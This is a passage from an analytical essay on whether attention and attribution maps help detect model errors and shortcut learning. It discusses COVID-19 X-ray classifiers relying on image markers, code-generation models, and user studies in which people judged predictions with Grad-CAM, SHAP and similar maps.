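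The difference between the two models is unlikely to be chance ($p \approx 0.003$), although with only 39 programs the true share for GPT-4 could be between about 2% and 21%. The difference may arise because GPT-4 had already solved most of the easy tasks, and its remaining errors came from tasks where overlooking a word is not the main difficulty. The result fits the claim poorly, because GPT-4's attention, measured by BERT masking, matched the programmers' much less closely than CodeGen's did, yet the researchers could trace a smaller share of its errors to attention. Current models are stronger than GPT-4, so I expect their errors to resemble GPT-4's more than CodeGen's.

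### Right answers for bad reasons

A model that relies on a shortcut may be right only while the shortcut matches the right answer. Chest X-rays are a well-documented case. Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 from X-rays, usually taking the positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital with 408 positive ones, mostly cropped from scientific publications. A network could then predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images. The second dataset's positive and negative X-rays also came from different collections, although it looked safer because all its images were from one region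 of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues used AUROC to score how well the networks told positive X-rays from negative ones. One set of networks scored 0.992 on new X-rays from the sources they were trained on and 0.76 on X-rays from the other dataset. The other set scored 0.995 and 0.70. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost between about half and three fifths of their advantage over guessing on X-rays from new hospitals. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs don't fully explain it.

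Attribution maps suggested a reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted laterality markers (letters marking the patient's left or right side), arrows, and the edges of the image. Radiologists don't routinely use these features to look for COVID-19.

The maps alone couldn't establish that the networks relied on the markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only from over 99.9% to about 99%, so other features of that image evidently kept the prediction high. Both changes were much larger than the typical effect of swapping random patches of the same size.

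An ordinary comparison of right and wrong answers would probably not have revealed this. In an invented example, a network relies on the marker in some X-rays and on the lungs in others. Relying on the marker gives the right diagnosis 99% of the time at the original hospitals and 50% of the time elsewhere, while relying on the lungs gives it 90% of the time everywhere.

| What the network relies on | Errors at the original hospitals | Errors at a new hospital |
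|---|---|---|
| The marker (unlike radiologists) | 1% | 50% |
| The lungs (like radiologists) | 10% | 10% |

At the original hospitals, mismatched attention goes with *fewer* errors. A researcher who tested the item-level claim there would conclude that mismatch is harmless or even a good sign, and would be badly wrong about the new hospital. Misalignment can thus predict failures that a familiar test set doesn't show. The coloured-square experiment by Bang and colleagues found the same pattern between networks rather than items, with the less aligned network more accurate until the square disappeared.

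The X-ray study doesn't show how well such a prediction would work. DeGrave and colleagues found suspicious regions in the maps, but they didn't measure how closely the maps matched radiologists' gaze, or check whether the X-rays with highlighted markers were the ones the networks got wrong elsewhere.

Many shortcuts also have no location that a map could highlight. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front, even at hospitals they weren't trained on. If either correlates with COVID-19 in the data, a network could use it while its map highlights the chest. Testing at a new hospital might not expose this, because the same correlation may hold there. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between positive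 and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image, so a network could rely on them even if its attention closely matched human attention.

These problems extend beyond a few early experiments. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models.

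Attention maps can also fail to reveal shortcuts in text models. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features? (2021)* describes a model trained on reviews with random labels. The researchers changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive, and to "a" in those labelled negative, so the articles were the only clue to the label. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles, but they received 8.6% of its attention. Since they made up 7.9% of the words, a reader of the attention map would have had almost no reason to suspect them.

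The VLMs that count four legs on a five-legged animal are a more recent example. They too had been right about ordinary animals for a reason that doesn't apply to this one.

### People asked to rate the maps

Researchers can measure how well a model's attention maps align with human attention. They can also show the maps to a person, who may notice things that no score measures.

Kou and colleagues showed maps to 22 students with an average of 5.6 years of programming experience. For each of eight tasks, the students read the description and CodeGen's program, then saw three versions of the description, each with the ten highest-scoring tokens highlighted. The scores came from SHAP in one version, gradients in another and attention weights in the third. The students rated each version from 1 to 7.

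SHAP scored highest for how well the highlighted words matched the students' own attention, averaging 5.13, against 4.59 for gradients and 3.62 for attention weights. The students also thought it better explained the program's success or failure, and they were keener to see it in their own work. Even so, 14 of the 22 said they lacked trust in the model after seeing the explanations. Several wanted to know which words had led to which parts of the code.

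These ratings measure preference. No student had to decide whether a program was correct, so the study doesn't show that any of the maps helps people find errors. The ratings also don't closely follow measured alignment. Over the full set of tasks, the ten tokens that the gradient method scored highest for CodeGen had an F1 score of 49% against the programmers' marks, compared with 41% for SHAP, yet the students felt SHAP matched their attention better. The eight tasks may have been unusual, or people may judge a map by a few striking words instead of by its overlap with everything they consider important.

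Gao and colleagues also asked people to judge maps rather than to look for errors. Their first network erred on 25% of the photographs with unreasonable maps and 10% of the others. When they repeated the ratings with a second network, which has a separate branch for producing attention maps, the error rates were 20% and 15% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.10$). The photographs, the task and the rating questions were the same, so how well these judgements warn of errors may depend heavily on the network.

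The second network also shows that maps can score better while people judge them worse. After further training on maps that a person had corrected, its average IoU with the human maps rose from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of its maps that raters considered reasonable fell from 23% to 6%. The new maps covered more of each person but also more of the background, which made them unreasonable by the raters' rules.

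In the first experiment, the raters took five days on average to judge four maps for each of 750 photographs. They could have classified the photographs themselves in much less time.

### People asked to catch errors

Two studies tested error detection directly. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments with 50 online participants each. In one kind of experiment, participants saw a picture and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. Some explanations were Grad-CAM maps, and others came from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and can show where it came from. The pictures were either birds, which the model had to identify by species, or ordinary ImageNet photographs.

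| Map and pictures | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 42.4% | 24.4% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 35.6% | 34.0% |

Someone who rejected predictions at random would have the same percentage in both columns. The participants did a little better, but in every row they believed more than half of the wrong predictions. If one prediction in five were wrong, only 23% of the bird predictions they rejected based on Grad-CAM would be errors.

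In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible answers and had to choose the right one. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the model had been right, but only 26% when it had been wrong. Guessing would give 25%. So the map for a right answer often stands out, but when the model errs, its maps give people almost no help in finding the correct answer.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high level of belief to confirmation bias. The experiments can't really show that the maps caused it, because no group made the same judgements without maps. They are also a hard test for attention mismatch, because the team hid the names of the predicted classes to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. Participants therefore couldn't object, for example, that a map centred on a lamp didn't fit a prediction of "dog".

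In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 online participants a picture, the model's label for it with a short definition and some examples, and the model's confidence. Participants then decided whether the label was right. Some saw nothing more. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from a perturbation method called Extremal Perturbation, or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. As a control, another group saw a map from a separate network that highlights the most eye-catching object in a picture. That map contains no information about the model under test.

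| Extra information | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the two maps of the model's evidence did not help people significantly more than the map made without using the model. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging the model's answers. The pictures were a deliberately difficult mix. A third of the model's answers were right, a third were wrong, and a third were wrong because the researchers had altered the picture to fool the model. Rejecting every answer would have scored about 67%, higher than any of the dog-breed groups.

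The maps look more useful when the results are reweighted to match how often each kind of unaltered picture occurs in ImageNet. People then judged 84.8% of answers correctly when shown only the model's confidence, and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. But the group shown the eye-catching-object map also did better, so at least part of the improvement doesn't come from seeing what the model used. Nguyen and colleagues also found that people who saw explanations of the model tended to accept more of its answers, right or wrong, which can by itself raise their score when most answers are right.

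The maps probably help so little because they look much the same for right and wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object in both cases. If a model mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the map highlights the bird, which is where a person would look too. Similar training pictures can reveal such a mistake, because they show that lorikeets have different colours. These pictures didn't help with dog breeds, perhaps because they often showed a breed that most people couldn't tell apart from the right one.

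Both studies also checked whether a map's overlap with the labelled object affected people's judgements. In *HIVE*, overlap barely correlated with participants' confidence in a prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.22 between overlap and correct judgements, and close to zero in most cases. They included only answers that the model got right, so their result is evidence that a well-placed map does little to help people accept a right answer, but not about whether a badly placed map helps them reject a wrong one.

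### People asked to find a shortcut

Maps might still help people reject a model that relies on a shortcut, even if they don't help with single answers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this with 200 people in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). About half of the participants had trained a model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) on whether they would recommend each for use. The team had trained some of the classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, and only some participants knew that there might be a shortcut.

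| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Model with shortcut, not warned | Normal model, warned | Model with shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The figures are median ratings. SmoothGrad is a gradient method that averages over several noisy copies of the picture. The concept test measures how strongly a prediction depends on a feature the user names in advance.

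Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective, because people who saw them didn't reject the defective model. That is a fair judgment of whether the maps are safe to rely on, but it understates their effect. Without an explanation, unwarned participants rated the two models equally. With SmoothGrad, they rated the defective one a point lower, at the middle of the scale, so the maps did make people hesitate about it.

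Maps can also raise false alarms. The team pasted a hospital tag onto pictures and measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For dog pictures, plain gradient maps had a similarity score of 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for a normal model that ignored it. These scores may partly reflect the large empty areas that such maps share. Someone who knew that the tag was irrelevant might have rejected the wrong model. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

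*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* is more optimistic. It proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. Even if it is right, a person looking at a map may not notice a difference that a score can detect.

The only group in the 2022 experiment that clearly turned against the defective model had both a warning and the concept test, and the test let them check directly for the suspected shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues also tested for a shortcut directly, by swapping the markers on the X-rays. They already suspected the networks had learned the wrong thing, used the maps to choose what to test, and based their conclusion on the swap.
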